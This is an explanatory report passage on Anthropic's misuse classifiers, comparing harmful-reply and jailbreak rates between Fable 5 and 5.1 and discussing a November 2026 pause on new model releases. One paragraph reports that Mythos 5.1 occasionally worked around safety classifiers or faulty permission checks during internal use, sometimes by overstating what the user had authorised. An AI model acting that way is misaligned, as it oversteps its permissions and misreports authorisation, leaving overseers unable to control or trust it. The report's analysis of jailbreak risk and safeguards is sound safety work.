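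The classifiers had more to block in some other subjects. On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, without the extra safeguards or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5, so harmful replies rose from about 3% to 5%. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, the two models were almost equal, at over 99.5%. This partly agrees with *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, mostly outside cybersecurity. Developers who build products on the model may not get the benefit of that system prompt.

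Anthropic also found, through monitoring, bypasses that involved no attacker. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but outside researchers in a reporting programme would not catch it, so developers have to look for it themselves.

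### The November 2026 pause on new releases

By late November, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers weren't good enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and that the pause had delayed some launches (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

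Johnson's article wrongly gives the length of the release delay as six weeks, a figure that comes from a separate decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The main aims of that postponement were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

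With the release pause, Anthropic chose to wait for a better classifier. In June, it had instead launched Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin to make up for an imprecise one. A more capable model needs a better classifier just to keep risk at the same level. If each successful bypass of a new model would do four times as much harm, the developer has to cut the number of successful bypasses to a quarter to keep the expected harm the same. Widening the margin again would prevent some bypasses, but it would also block more requests from the programmers and biologists who already complain about blocks.

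Much of the harm from waiting falls on the company, because a rival may release first. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible choices can spread through competition, because job candidates and customers favour companies that make them. For a release pause, that depends on whether customers prefer a delayed model with better safeguards to a competitor's model they can use today.

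In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no date for ending the pause and doesn't define the standard the classifiers must meet. A published target, such as a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum number of hours of expert testing without a universal bypass, would let outsiders judge whether the classifiers have improved enough by the time releases resume.
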